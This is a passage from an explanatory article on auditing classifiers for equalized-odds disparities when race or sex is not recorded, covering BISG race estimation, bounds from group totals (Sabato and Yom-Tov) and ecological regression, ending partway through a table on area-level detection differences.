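# Measuring equalized-odds disparities when group membership is not recorded

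## What is an equalized-odds gap, and why is group membership often missing?

Equalized odds is a fairness criterion for classifiers, the models that sort people into two classes, such as likely and unlikely to have a disease. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the criterion, which a classifier meets when its error rates are the same in every group. The groups come from a protected attribute A, such as race or sex. To check the criterion, an auditor needs each person's prediction, true outcome and group. Most organisations have the predictions and learn many of the outcomes in time, but they often have no record of the group.

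### Error rates and the gap between groups

Suppose a clinic network runs a diabetes screening model on 10,000 patients, then gives every patient a blood test to find out who has the disease. The minority group has 2,000 patients and the majority group has 8,000. The base rate, the share of a group that has the disease, is 10% in both. Each group has its own confusion matrix, a four-cell table of predictions against true outcomes.

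| | Diabetes, flagged | Diabetes, missed | No diabetes, flagged | No diabetes, not flagged | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority (2,000) | 120 | 80 | 270 | 1,530 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Majority (8,000) | 640 | 160 | 720 | 6,480 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Everyone (10,000) | 760 | 240 | 990 | 8,010 | 0.76 | 0.11 |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with the condition whom the classifier flags. For the minority, that is 120 out of 200, or 0.60. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the condition whom the classifier flags, which for the minority is 270 out of 1,800, or 0.15. The equalized-odds gap is the pair of differences in these rates, minority minus majority, which here are −0.20 in TPR and +0.05 in FPR. The model misses two in five minority patients with diabetes, compared with one in five majority patients with diabetes, and sends a larger share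 of minority patients without diabetes for an unnecessary follow-up.

Keeping the TPR and FPR gaps separate helps show whether changing one group's cut-off could close both. Most screening models produce a score and flag everyone above a cut-off, so lowering the cut-off for one group would raise both its TPR and its FPR. In the clinic's data, the minority has the lower TPR and the higher FPR, so changing its cut-off could not close both gaps. The model distinguishes sick from healthy people less well in that group.

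In the notation of Hardt and colleagues, Y is the true outcome (1 for diabetes) and Ŷ is the prediction (1 for a flag). Equalized odds holds when Ŷ and A are independent conditional on Y. With two groups and two outcomes this comes to

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

The line for y = 1 requires equal true-positive rates across groups, and the line for y = 0 requires equal false-positive rates. Equal opportunity, a weaker criterion from the same paper, keeps only the line for y = 1. Hardt and colleagues had lending in mind, where Y = 1 means repaying the loan. Under equal opportunity, people who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan in every group, but the chance can differ between groups for people who would default. In the clinic example, equal opportunity compares the true-positive rates, 0.60 and 0.80, but not the false-positive rates.

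Demographic parity ignores the true outcome and requires only that the classifier flag the same share of each group. The clinic's model flags 390 of 2,000 minority patients (19.5%) and 1,360 of 8,000 majority patients (17%). The minority rate is slightly higher because the extra false alarms more than make up for the missed cases. This illustrates one of Hardt and colleagues' two objections to demographic parity, that a decision-maker can match the percentages while choosing the right people in one group and the wrong people in the other. Their other objection concerns unequal base rates. If 15% of the minority and 10% of the majority had diabetes, a perfect test would flag 15% and 10% and so fail demographic parity, although a perfect test always satisfies equalized odds.

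Hardt and colleagues call all of these criteria oblivious because they depend only on the joint distribution of prediction, outcome and group. For the clinic, that means the eight counts in the top two rows of the table, which Hardt and colleagues assume the auditor has. Without the group column, only the bottom row is left, and it is compatible with no gap. If the model had flagged 152 of the 200 minority patients with diabetes and 608 of the 800 majority ones, along with 198 healthy minority patients and 792 healthy majority patients, the totals would be the same, but both groups would have a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.11.

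### Why the group is missing

A model that never sees race or sex can still discriminate by it, because other features often predict the protected attribute well enough to stand in for it. Hardt and colleagues therefore reject "fairness through unawareness", the idea that withholding the attribute from a model prevents discrimination. Removing the attribute from the model's inputs can leave the equalized-odds gap in place, and removing it from the organisation's records also prevents anyone from measuring the gap directly.

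In US consumer credit, group membership is often missing because the law limits what lenders may ask. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, writes Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, a creditor generally may not ask applicants their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. However, mortgage lenders usually have to collect race, ethnicity and sex so that regulators can monitor them, and larger lenders to small businesses have a similar duty. Any creditor may also ask as part of a "self-test" of its own compliance if it tells applicants that they need not answer. Credit-card issuers and car lenders ordinarily have no group labels.

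The self-test exception offers lenders limited help. The CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* shields the results from regulators and plaintiffs, so long as the lender corrects any likely violation. To qualify, a test must produce information that the lender could not get from its own loan files, for instance by sending in fictitious applicants. A statistical analysis of existing files does not qualify. On that wording, a lender that estimates its customers' race from names and addresses already on file, and then finds a gap, has produced evidence that regulators and plaintiffs can demand to see.

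Two CFPB rules changed fair-lending regulation in 2026, and the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summarises both. The rule of 22 April removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a lending practice could be illegal even without intent to discriminate, if it had a discriminatory effect that the lender could not justify. The CFPB now holds that ECOA imposes no such liability. Its summary lists no change to the ban on asking about group membership, so lenders still mostly cannot collect this information, and they have one fewer federal reason to estimate it. The rule took effect on 21 July. Fair-housing groups and two companies had already sued in Washington, but they did not seek a preliminary injunction, and Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) gives 12 January 2027 as the date for the last brief. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026),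 a press release from one of the organisations representing the plaintiffs in a second suit, reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed that suit on 29 October.

The other rule, dated 1 May, narrowed the small-business exception. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements* reports that lenders must collect data only if they make at least 1,000 small-business loans a year, up from 100. The CFPB also dropped the finer race and ethnicity categories. Collection starts on 1 January 2028, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Issues Final Section 1071 Rule* (2026).

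In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law, allows organisations to process data on race, religion or sexuality only under strict conditions. In July 2026 the EU amended its AI Act through Regulation 2026/1744 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). According to the law firm DLA Piper, the new Article 4a gives providers of high-risk AI systems a legal basis for processing such data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work effectively. Better estimates made without individual labels therefore weaken the legal case for collecting those labels.

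In health care, group labels are missing mostly because records are incomplete, not because of a comparable ban. Commercial health plans need their members' race to address disparities but often lack it, as Elliott, Morrison and colleagues (2009) note in *Using the Census Bureau's Surname List to Improve Estimates of Race/Ethnicity*. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked for racial data on everyone treated for symptoms, but state and local collection efforts frequently left it out, according to Andrus and Villeneuve's *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (2022). Hospitals that do record race may record it late.

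In many of the remaining cases, group membership is missing because companies are reluctant to ask for it. Andrus and Villeneuve describe legal teams that advise against collecting anything the law doesn't require, and companies that expect customers to be suspicious if asked. Some firms would rather not know, because discovering discrimination without a plan to fix it exposes them to liability.

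### Proxies and BISG

Andrus and Villeneuve point out that in many domains the law forbids asking for the protected attribute but does not forbid using an estimate of it to look for discrimination. Auditors therefore tend to use proxies, which are observed variables that carry information about the attribute. In the United States, the usual proxies for race are surname and address, typically combined using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The two complement each other because surnames distinguish poorly between Black and white Americans, while addresses are poor at identifying Asian Americans and Latinos, according to the Center for Inclusive Democracy's *Identification of Race and Ethnicity in the Voter File*.

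BISG starts from a census list that gives the racial make-up of each surname, then updates that figure with the address by Bayes' theorem. For a person with surname s who lives in area g, the probability of belonging to group r is

Pr(r | s, g) = Pr(g | r) × Pr(r | s) ÷ [the sum of the same product over all groups].

The address term, Pr(g | r), is the share of the group's population that lives in the area, which is easy to confuse with the group's share of the area's residents. Suppose 30% of people with a patient's surname belong to the minority and 70% to the majority, and the patient's neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 1,000 of the country's minority residents and 1 in every 1,000 of its majority residents. Multiplying the surname and address terms gives 0.30 × 0.003 = 0.0009 for the minority and 0.70 × 0.001 = 0.0007 for the majority. Dividing 0.0009 by their sum, 0.0016, gives a 56%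 chance that the patient belongs to the minority, up from 30% based on surname alone.

That 0.56 is a group probability. An analyst who needs a yes or no can round it to an estimated group label, "minority", but that label has a 44% chance of being wrong, and such errors bias the measured gap.

The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated within a group, which fails where families of one national origin share both names and neighbourhoods. Gaps in the census also cause errors. *Addressing census data problems in race imputation*, by Imai, Olivella and Rosenman, describes areas where the census counts no members of a minority although some live there. The address term is then zero, which makes the result zero even if the surname strongly suggests that minority. Many surnames, especially those of minorities, are also missing from the surname list. Still, the method works well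 enough that it has spread through government, academia and industry. Elliott and colleagues checked it against the self-reported race of 1,921,133 members of a national health plan and found a high correlation.

Both collecting the attribute and inferring it carry risks for people. Self-reports are probably the most accurate source and give people some control, but many decline to answer. Inference covers everyone, including those who would have declined, often without their knowledge. Andrus and Villeneuve consider it among the riskiest methods for accuracy and for privacy. BISG can only sort people into the census categories, so it groups together Asian American and Pacific Islander populations whose health and schooling differ considerably. Data can also be put to new uses. The US government built a tool called PATTERN, trained partly on demographic data, to assess prisoners' risk of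 reoffending, and in March 2020 directed the Bureau of Prisons to use it in deciding whom to move to home confinement. In *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity*, Bogen (2024) weighs these dangers against the harm of never measuring discrimination, and advises organisations to prefer, where possible, methods that create no sensitive record tied to an individual.

### Four data situations

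How much an auditor can learn about the clinic's gap depends on what information about the group is available. Four situations cover most cases.

- Totals by group. The clinic knows that the model flagged 390 of 2,000 minority patients, and a disease registry shows that 200 of the 2,000 have diabetes. Nobody knows how many patients are in both counts, and that number, 120, is what the TPR requires.
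- The group make-up of areas. The clinic can compute the model's error rates for each neighbourhood, and the census gives each neighbourhood's minority share. Bogen warns against reading such comparisons too directly: a difference between mostly Black and mostly white zip codes does not establish a difference between Black and white people.
- A second dataset that links proxies to group. The clinic's file has predictions, outcomes, surnames and addresses. Another source, such as the census tables behind BISG, connects surnames and addresses to race. No single dataset contains both outcome and group.
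- A small sample with true labels. Some patients have answered a survey about their race, and the rest have not. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, call this partial missingness, as opposed to the complete missingness that a ban on asking produces.

The auditor can compute the gap directly from the small sample of patients who answered, but the estimate would be imprecise. A random sample of 500 of the clinic's patients would include about 100 from the minority, of whom about ten would have diabetes. The estimate of the minority's TPR would be based on those ten people and have a standard error of about 0.15, compared with a true gap of 0.20.

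## What do group totals of predictions and outcomes reveal about error rates?

An auditor of the clinic's diabetes model may know only each group's size, its base rate and the share of it that the model flags. The minority has 2,000 people, a base rate of 10% and a flagged share of 19.5%, and the majority has 8,000 people, a base rate of 10% and a flagged share of 17.0%. Outsiders can sometimes assemble totals like these for a model they have never seen. For example, a health insurer may publish how many people in each state it labels as at risk of diabetes, and government agencies publish how common diabetes is in each state.

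### One equation and two unknowns

Some of the people a model flags have the condition and the rest do not. As a share of the whole group, flagged people with the condition come to base rate × TPR, and flagged people without it come to (1 − base rate) × FPR. Adding the two gives

share flagged = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR.

The auditor knows the share flagged and the base rate, which leaves one equation with two unknowns for each group:

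- minority: 0.195 = 0.10 × TPR + 0.90 × FPR
- majority: 0.170 = 0.10 × TPR + 0.90 × FPR

The minority's TPR could be anything from 0% to 100%, but its FPR can only be between 10.6% and 21.7%. Nine in ten patients don't have diabetes, so a small change in the FPR offsets a large change in the TPR.

These totals do rule out equalized odds. If both groups had the same TPR and the same FPR, then with equal base rates the model would flag the same share of each. Subtracting the majority's equation from the minority's gives

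0.025 = 0.10 × (gap in TPR) + 0.90 × (gap in FPR).

The true gaps, −0.20 and +0.05, satisfy this. So do +0.25 and 0, which would mean that the model finds a larger share of the minority's diabetes cases and raises false alarms equally often in both groups. Gaps of 0 and about +0.03 also fit. The TPR gap could lie anywhere from −1 to +1. The auditor knows that the model treats the groups unequally, but cannot tell which rate differs or which group is worse off.

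When base rates differ, a classifier that satisfies equalized odds must obey a simple rule:

difference in share flagged = difference in base rate × (TPR − FPR).

If equalized odds holds, the gap in flag rates can't be larger than the gap in base rates, because TPR − FPR is never more than 1. This check is quick, but its result depends heavily on the base rates. The flags rule out equalized odds if 10% of the minority has diabetes. If 15% did, equalized odds would require TPR − FPR to be 0.5, and a TPR of 0.62 with an FPR of 0.12 would fit both groups exactly.

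### How accurate can a fair classifier be?

Sabato and Yom-Tov have worked out how much an auditor can learn from such totals. Their 2020 machine-learning conference paper, *Bounding the Fairness and Accuracy of Classifiers from Population Statistics*, presents the method. Their 2026 paper, *Bounding the Fairness of a Classifier Using Population-Level Statistics*, gives full proofs, a faster algorithm and more experiments.

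They begin with a classifier that its owner has disclosed to be fair, perhaps because the owner used a procedure that enforces equalized odds. One TPR and one FPR then hold for every group. Finding the lowest error that fits the totals is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve easily because everything in it is linear:

- minimise the sum, over groups, of population share × [base rate × (1 − TPR) + (1 − base rate) × FPR];
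- subject to base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR = share flagged in every group, with TPR and FPR between 0 and 1.

Each group's equation is a straight line on a plot with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical axis, and a fair classifier is a point that lies on all the lines. Two groups with unequal base rates have lines with different slopes, which meet at one point at most. The totals therefore allow at most one FPR and TPR for a fair classifier, which fixes its error and leaves nothing to minimise. If the lines have no common point inside the unit square, no fair classifier fits the totals.

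Sabato and Yom-Tov illustrate this with two regions of equal size.

| | Base rate | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 30% | 50% |
| Right | 70% | 70% |

The most accurate classifier that fits the group totals would flag everyone who has the condition. It would make no errors in the Right region and raise 20 false alarms per 100 people in the Left, for an overall error of 10%. But its FPR would be 2/7, about 29%, in the Left and zero in the Right, which violates equalized odds. To fit the same totals, a classifier that satisfies equalized odds must have a TPR of 0.85 and an FPR of 0.35 in both regions, which gives an overall error of 25%.

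So the same totals fit both an unfair classifier that is wrong for 10% of people and a fair one that is wrong for 25%. An auditor who learns that the classifier is fair can deduce that its error rate is 25%, so any other published error rate implies that it is unfair.

Because real totals have sampling error, the lines for many groups, such as the fifty states, will almost never pass through a single point, even if the classifier is perfectly fair. Sabato, Treister and Yom-Tov (2022), in *Fairness and Unfairness in Binary and Multiclass Classification*, suggest replacing each equation with a pair of inequalities that allow for the margin of error. The alternative is to calculate the least unfairness consistent with the totals, instead of testing whether the classifier is fair.

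### Unfairness as a number of people

Sabato and Yom-Tov define unfairness as the fraction of the population that the classifier treats differently from a common baseline, which consists of one TPR and one FPR. Within each group, and separately for people with and without the condition, some people receive the baseline treatment and the rest receive some other treatment. Nobody observes who received which, so the definition uses the baseline and the split that minimize the number of people treated differently.

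If a is the baseline rate and b is the group's own rate (a TPR or an FPR), the smallest fraction that must have received different treatment is

- 1 − b/a, when b is below a;
- 1 − (1 − b)/(1 − a), when b is above a;
- 0, when they are equal.

In the clinic's full data, the majority's rates are a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10, which serve here as the baseline. The model flags 120 of the 200 minority patients with diabetes. This would happen if 150 of them received the majority's treatment, with 120 flags and 30 misses, and the model always missed the other 50. The formula gives the same share, 1 − 0.60/0.80 = 25%. Of the 1,800 minority patients without diabetes, 1,700 could have received the majority's treatment, which produces 170 flags, while the model always flagged the other 100. Together, 150 of the clinic's 10,000 patients received different treatment, so the unfairness is 1.5%. Using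 the minority's rates as the baseline would raise the number to 2,800 patients, because the differently treated patients would then all come from the much larger majority. Sabato and Yom-Tov prove that each baseline rate can always be one of the groups' own rates, or else 0 or 1, so a computer has only a short list to try.

They prefer this measure to the usual differences and ratios of rates because a difference is close to zero whenever the outcome is rare, a ratio can grow without limit, and fifty states give 1,225 pairs to compare. This measure is a fraction of the population, so it is easy to interpret and is on the same scale as the error rate.

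The measure can hide a large equalized-odds gap, though, because it is a fraction of the whole population and small groups contribute little to it. The clinic's model misses minority patients with diabetes twice as often as majority ones, yet its unfairness is only 1.5%. If a group makes up 2% of the population and everyone else gets identical treatment, unfairness cannot exceed 2% however badly the group fares. The measure also has no sign, so it doesn't show which group does worse. It becomes tiny for rare diseases too, although Sabato and Yom-Tov say it stays meaningful there. In their cancer experiments, they divide it by the number of true cases.

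### The lowest discrepancy that fits the totals

With only totals, neither unfairness nor error is identified, but the totals limit how small both can be at once. Sabato and Yom-Tov combine the two into a discrepancy:

discrepancy = β × unfairness + (1 − β) × error.

The weight β, between 0 and 1, sets how much unfairness counts relative to error. If a wrong prediction is twice as harmful as an unfair treatment, β is 1/3. The algorithm finds the smallest discrepancy that any classifier with the given totals could have. This is the least possible unfairness when β is 1 and the least possible error when β is 0. The least possible error is the gap between each group's base rate and the share of the group that is flagged, averaged across groups in proportion to their size. The values of β in between trace a Pareto curve of the best possible combinations of unfairness and error, and the real classifier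 cannot lie below it. If the owner has published an upper limit on the error, the auditor can use the curve to find the minimum unfairness of the classifier.

For the clinic, the least possible error is 7.5% and the least possible unfairness is 0.5%, or 50 people. The true figures are 12.3% and 1.5%. At the majority's flag rate of 17%, the minority would have received 340 flags, but it received 390. Treating one person differently adds at most one flag, so the model must have treated at least 50 people differently. The auditor's minimum is a third of the true unfairness because two effects partly cancel. Compared with the majority's rates, the model raises 90 extra false alarms in the minority and detects 40 fewer cases of diabetes, and the totals show only the net difference of 50.

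The calculation is harder with many groups. Each group has an unknown FPR, from which its equation gives the TPR, and the baseline adds two more unknowns, so fifty states give 52 unknowns. Sabato and Yom-Tov narrow the search to four candidate FPRs per group. With the baseline fixed, each group's cost is made of straight segments that bend upwards, so its lowest point must be at a bend or at an end. The candidates are the FPR that matches the baseline's, the FPR at which the group's TPR matches the baseline's, and the two ends of the range that the equation allows.

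As the baseline then varies, the total cost is concave between certain breakpoints, so its minimum must be at one of them. This leaves a finite list of possible baselines, plus one line for each group containing the baselines that satisfy that group's equation. The algorithm searches each line on a grid, with finer steps where the cost changes quickly. An ordinary two-dimensional grid would be impractical for rare cancers, because occurrence rates of about one in a million would require about 10¹² points.

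The result is the best possible lower bound, up to a tolerance that the user chooses, because a classifier with those totals could attain it. The totals don't give a useful upper bound, as Sabato and Yom-Tov explained in the first version. Consider a perfect test that flags exactly the 10% of people who are ill. The totals would be the same if it flagged only healthy people, but it would be wrong for 20% of the population. An auditor can therefore use totals to show that a classifier is unfair, but not that it is fair.

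The exact search works because the classifier has only two classes. *Disparate Conditional Prediction in Multiclass Classifiers* (Sabato, Treister and Yom-Tov, 2025) extends the measure to more classes and calls it disparate conditional prediction. Under the paper's definition, a classifier is fair only if every group has the same rate of each kind of mistake. The kind can matter a great deal. Sabato and colleagues point out that a patient whose heart attack is mistaken for an anxiety attack may get no care, while mistaking it for a stroke may delay care.

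Nobody knows an efficient way to compute the multiclass measure exactly, even from complete confusion matrices, so Sabato and colleagues calculate a lower and an upper bound. For 15 classifiers with three to nine classes, the bounds coincided in seven cases, and the upper bound was at most 2.85 times the lower. With totals alone, their search for the least unfairness consistent with those totals may stop above the true minimum. According to their 2022 preprint, a large result is therefore only a warning, whereas a small one shows that the totals cannot prove any greater unfairness.

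### How close the bound comes to the truth

To test the bound, Sabato and Yom-Tov needed classifiers whose true unfairness they could calculate. They used about 1.1 million records from the 1990 US census that gave the state where the person worked, and treated that state as the protected attribute. For each of 410 problems of predicting one attribute of a person from the others, they trained a linear model and a decision tree on half of the records, which produced more than 800 classifiers. They then computed the true unfairness of each classifier on the other half and compared it with the lower bound they got from state totals alone.

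The median bound was 48% of the true unfairness for the linear models and 23% for the decision trees. In 97% of cases, the bound was at least a tenth of the true value. Sabato and Yom-Tov conjecture that the two model types differ because trees make more local decisions, which may make them less fair.

They describe the bound as tight in practical settings, which seems generous. For half of the trees, the true unfairness was more than four times the bound. An auditor who has only totals can't tell whether a particular classifier is that far above its bound, so the bound is more useful for flagging unfairness than for estimating its size.

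Group totals constrain error rates less when nearly everyone belongs to one of two groups, which is the usual situation for sex and often for race. Fifty lines in the square rarely share a point, so a fair classifier rarely fits the totals of fifty states, but two lines usually cross, often inside the square. Sabato and Yom-Tov tested the two-group case on two data sets common in fairness research. Adult covers over 48,000 people, and the task is to predict whether they earn more than $50,000. COMPAS covers over 5,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. On each data set, they trained an ordinary classifier and a second version that gave extra weight to positive cases.

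| Data and groups | Classifier | True unfairness | Lower bound from totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | Ordinary | 5.10% | 0.52% |
| Adult, race | Ordinary | 4.79% | 0.27% |
| Adult, sex | Reweighted | 7.49% | 2.07% |
| Adult, race | Reweighted | 6.00% | 0.52% |
| COMPAS, race | Ordinary | 10.44% | 3.34% |
| COMPAS, race | Reweighted | 10.91% | 3.59% |

The quick check on flags and base rates explains much of this pattern. In COMPAS, the ordinary classifier flagged 51.6% of African-American defendants and 28.2% of Caucasian ones, a gap of 23.4 points, while their base rates differ by only 16.6 points. A fair classifier can't have a larger gap in flags than in base rates, so the bound is well above zero. In Adult, the ordinary classifier's flags differ between men and women by 18.8 points and the base rates by 19.1. A fair classifier that was almost perfect, with a TPR near 1 and an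 FPR near 0, would come close to producing those totals. The real classifier is wrong for 16% of people, but the totals don't rule out the near-perfect one. Publishing the error rate wouldn't help much either, because the procedure treats a published error as an upper limit, and a near-perfect classifier's error is well below it.

The Adult dataset records five races, which in principle gives five equations. But three of the groups together make up less than 5% of the people, and treating a small group differently adds no more to the unfairness than that group's share of the people.

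The trade-off between accuracy and fairness also tends to disappear with two groups. In three of the six experiments, the same hypothetical classifier had both the least error and the least unfairness, so changing β made no difference. Sabato and Yom-Tov suggest this is common when a classifier flags too many people in every group, or too few in every group.

### When the totals are wrong

Unfairness is a fraction of people, so if the totals match a population that differs from the real one for at most 1% of people, the calculated unfairness is off by at most one percentage point, according to Sabato and Yom-Tov. Errors in group sizes can add up. If each of fifty states' population shares is off by a tenth of a percentage point, the result could be off by as much as five points.

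But the clinic's totals prove an unfairness of only 0.5%, so an error that affects about 0.5% of patients could erase the finding. Suppose the disease registry had overlooked 55 minority patients with undiagnosed diabetes. The minority's base rate would then be 12.75%, and the same flags would fit a model with a TPR of 0.99 and an FPR of 0.08 in both groups. Any registry is likely to miss undiagnosed cases, and it may well miss more of them in a group with less access to doctors.

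### Searches, polls and cancer deaths

Sabato and Yom-Tov also applied the method to cases where the true error rates are unknown. In one experiment, they wanted to use Bing queries to find people with cancer as possible participants in an anonymous study. Their classifier flagged users who, in the first half of 2019, had searched Bing for "I have" or "diagnosed with" followed by the name of the cancer. It ignored queries that mentioned a relative or a pet, and questions such as whether the user had the disease. They took the number of cases in each state from official statistics. Of the 18 cancers they looked at, they dropped eight for which the classifier flagged more than twice or less than half as many people as had the disease.

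The results for the other ten classifiers are relative to the number of true cases. For every 100 people with breast cancer, the classifier must have treated at least 12 people differently from the baseline because of their state. For stomach cancer, it must have done so for at least 35. If the thyroid and skin cancer classifiers each make no more than 35 errors per 100 cases, their unfairness is at least 18 and 28 per 100 cases, respectively. With unfairness weighted three times as heavily as error, the lowest possible combined score was 0.23 for breast cancer and 0.42 for stomach cancer. Sabato and Yom-Tov concluded that the lung cancer classifier was the most promising for further study, and that many of the others were certain to do badly on both measures.

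Some of this unfairness may come from the data. Bing's users are not representative of each state's residents, while the cancer statistics cover everyone. In the first version, Sabato and Yom-Tov adjusted the flags for the share of search-engine users in each state, which corrects for the number of users but not for their age or health. For the breast cancer classifier, a mismatch of 12 people per 100 cases would be enough to explain the whole finding. The method is probably more useful here for discarding bad classifiers, as they did, than for concluding that some states' patients are treated unfairly.

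Sabato and Yom-Tov's second application treats ten polls before the 2016 US presidential election as if each were the output of a classifier that predicts who will vote for the Democrat. They use the Democratic share a poll predicted in a state as the share flagged, and the actual result as the base rate. Later polls were not always more accurate than earlier ones. Of two polls from 6 November, one must have had an unfairness across states of at least 5% (about 2% in the 2020 version), while the other could have had less. At unfairness levels above that, the poll with the higher minimum unfairness had the lower minimum error. Sabato and Yom-Tov think this may hint at a more biased polling method, but ordinary sampling error in states where a poll reached few people would look much the same.

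The third application, on access to health care, uses no real classifier. For ten cancers, Sabato and Yom-Tov imagined a classifier that predicts death at the national rate for diagnosed patients in every state. If a state's deaths differ from that prediction, the classifier must be either inaccurate or unfair. They interpret unfairness as the share of people whose disease is unusual or whom the health system treats differently, and error as a sign of unequal access to screening and care. For several cancers, allowing a little unfairness reduced the minimum error considerably.

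They then looked for explanations of the unfairness figures. Across the ten cancers, the unfairness of the death predictions rose with the five-year survival rate (correlation 0.79). They guess that good treatment makes more difference in cancers that people can survive. Another possible explanation is screening, because states that look harder for thyroid or breast cancer will diagnose more mild cases, which raises the predicted deaths but not the actual ones. They also report a correlation of 0.50 between the unfairness of the search-query classifiers and the cost of care, which they call strong. But it is based on only nine cancers, and a correlation that large among nine points would occur by chance about one time in six.

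In all these applications the protected attribute is the state, because election offices and health agencies publish outcomes by state and a company usually knows which state its customers live in. To count flags by race, the company would have to know the race of the people it flagged. An organisation without group labels can therefore seldom produce the totals that the method needs for race, unless it can estimate them from area-level data, for instance by regression across areas with different racial compositions.

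## Can error rates be recovered from the demographic make-up of areas?

If the clinic has its patients' addresses but not their race, the census can supply the minority share of each neighbourhood. If the model misses more cases of diabetes in neighbourhoods with a larger minority share, that pattern contains some information about the gap between the groups. Statisticians use the term ecological inference for drawing conclusions about people from figures for the areas where they live. They have mainly used it to estimate how racial groups vote, because ballots are secret and precincts publish only totals.

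### A line through the neighbourhoods

Among a neighbourhood's patients with diabetes, the share whom the model flags is a weighted average of the two groups' true-positive rates:

detection rate = s × TPR(minority) + (1 − s) × TPR(majority),

where s is the minority share among those patients. If each group's TPR is the same everywhere, the detection rate falls on a straight line when plotted against s, and the slope of the line is the gap in TPR. The same reasoning applies to the FPR among patients without diabetes.

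Suppose the clinic's 10,000 patients live in two neighbourhoods, and the base rate is 10% for both groups in each.

| | Patients | Minority share | With diabetes | Detected | Detection rate | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillside | 7,500 | 0.1 | 750 | 585 | 0.78 | 0.105 |
| Riverside | 2,500 | 0.5 | 250 | 175 | 0.70 | 0.125 |

The TPR falls by 0.08 as s rises by 0.4, a slope of −0.20, which is the true gap. Extending the line to s = 0 gives the majority's TPR of 0.80, and extending it to s = 1 gives the minority's 0.60. The FPR rises by 0.02 over the same range, a slope of +0.05, which is also the true gap.

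Leo Goodman proposed this method in 1953. With many areas, the analyst fits the line by least squares, which is usually called Goodman's regression or ecological regression. Each group's rate may vary between areas, as long as the variation is unrelated to the areas' make-up.

Goodman advised against using the regression when its assumptions fail, but courts and expert witnesses later used it widely. *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem* (King, 1997) describes a 1994 trial over Ohio's legislative districts in which an expert witness reported that 109.63% of Black voters in one district had voted for the Democrat. Of the witness's 23 estimates, 13 were above 100%.

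### Bounds, and King's combination

Duncan and Davis published a method in the same year as Goodman that needs no assumption about behaviour. It computes the highest and lowest group rates that the figures for each area allow. In Riverside, 125 minority and 125 majority patients have diabetes, and the model detected 175 of the 250. Even if it detected all 125 majority patients, it must have detected at least 50 minority patients. In Hillside, it could have detected all 75 minority patients with diabetes or none of them.

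Across both neighbourhoods, the model detected between 50 and 200 of the 200 minority patients with diabetes, and the rest of the 760 detected patients belong to the majority. The TPR gap is between −0.64 and +0.30, and the FPR gap is between −0.14 and +0.53. Given the shares, the gaps must lie within these ranges, but both ranges include zero, so neither shows which group is worse off. The ranges would be narrower if the neighbourhoods were more segregated, because in an area where everyone belongs to one group, the area's rate is exactly that group's rate.

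King combined the two methods. In Riverside, the two TPRs must add up to 1.4, so the possible pairs form a line segment. King assumed that the pairs of rates in all areas come from one bell-shaped distribution, cut off at 0 and 1. He used the areas together to estimate the most likely point on each segment, so no estimate can exceed 100%. He checked the model against known answers, including turnout by race in 3,262 Louisiana precincts, and concluded that it works in practice and is robust to aggregation bias.

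That last conclusion is disputed. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, show that the basic model relies on the same assumption as Goodman's regression, that group rates are unrelated to the make-up of the area. The bounds rule out impossible answers, but an estimate within them can still be wrong.

### The census counts residents, not people with diabetes

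The equation needs the minority share among patients with diabetes, while the census gives the minority share of residents. The two agree in the example only because the groups have the same base rate and the clinic's patients have the same demographic make-up as the neighbourhood.

Suppose instead that 15% of minority patients and 10% of majority patients have diabetes. Then s is 0.14 in Hillside and 0.60 in Riverside, and the detection rates are 0.77 and 0.68. Regressing these rates on the census shares of 0.1 and 0.5 gives a TPR gap of −0.23. If the two neighbourhoods were 60% and 90% minority, the same regression would give −0.16. It can therefore overstate or understate the TPR gap, depending on which areas the clinic serves. The FPR gap hardly changes (+0.049), because most people in both groups don't have diabetes.

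An auditor who knows each group's base rate can correct the share:

s = m × base rate(minority) ÷ [m × base rate(minority) + (1 − m) × base rate(majority)],

where m is the minority share of residents. Without the base rates, there is another way, because the clinic knows who has diabetes. The auditor runs two regressions on m. One is for the share of all patients who have diabetes, which is 10.5% in Hillside and 12.5% in Riverside. The other is for the share who have diabetes and were flagged, which is 8.1% and 8.5%. Extended to an all-minority neighbourhood, the lines reach 15% and 9%, and 9 ÷ 15 is the minority's TPR of 0.60. Extended to an all-majority one, they reach 10% and 8%, which gives 0.80.

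This works only if base rates, as well as TPRs, are unrelated to the make-up of the area. That is a strong assumption, because diabetes depends on age and income. Neither correction helps if the clinic's patients differ from their neighbours, for instance if majority residents of Riverside mostly go to a private doctor.

### When detection differs by area

The more serious problem arises when the model works better in some areas than in others for every group. Suppose Hillside is rural, and its poorer clinics keep patchy records that give the model little information. Riverside is urban, near a teaching hospital with complete records. In both places, the model's TPR is 0.20 lower for minority patients.

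| | Minority TPR | Majority TPR | s | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillside | 39/75 = 0.52 | 486/675 = 0.72 | 0.1 | 0.70 |
| Riverside | 90/125 = 0.72 | 115/125 = 0.92 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
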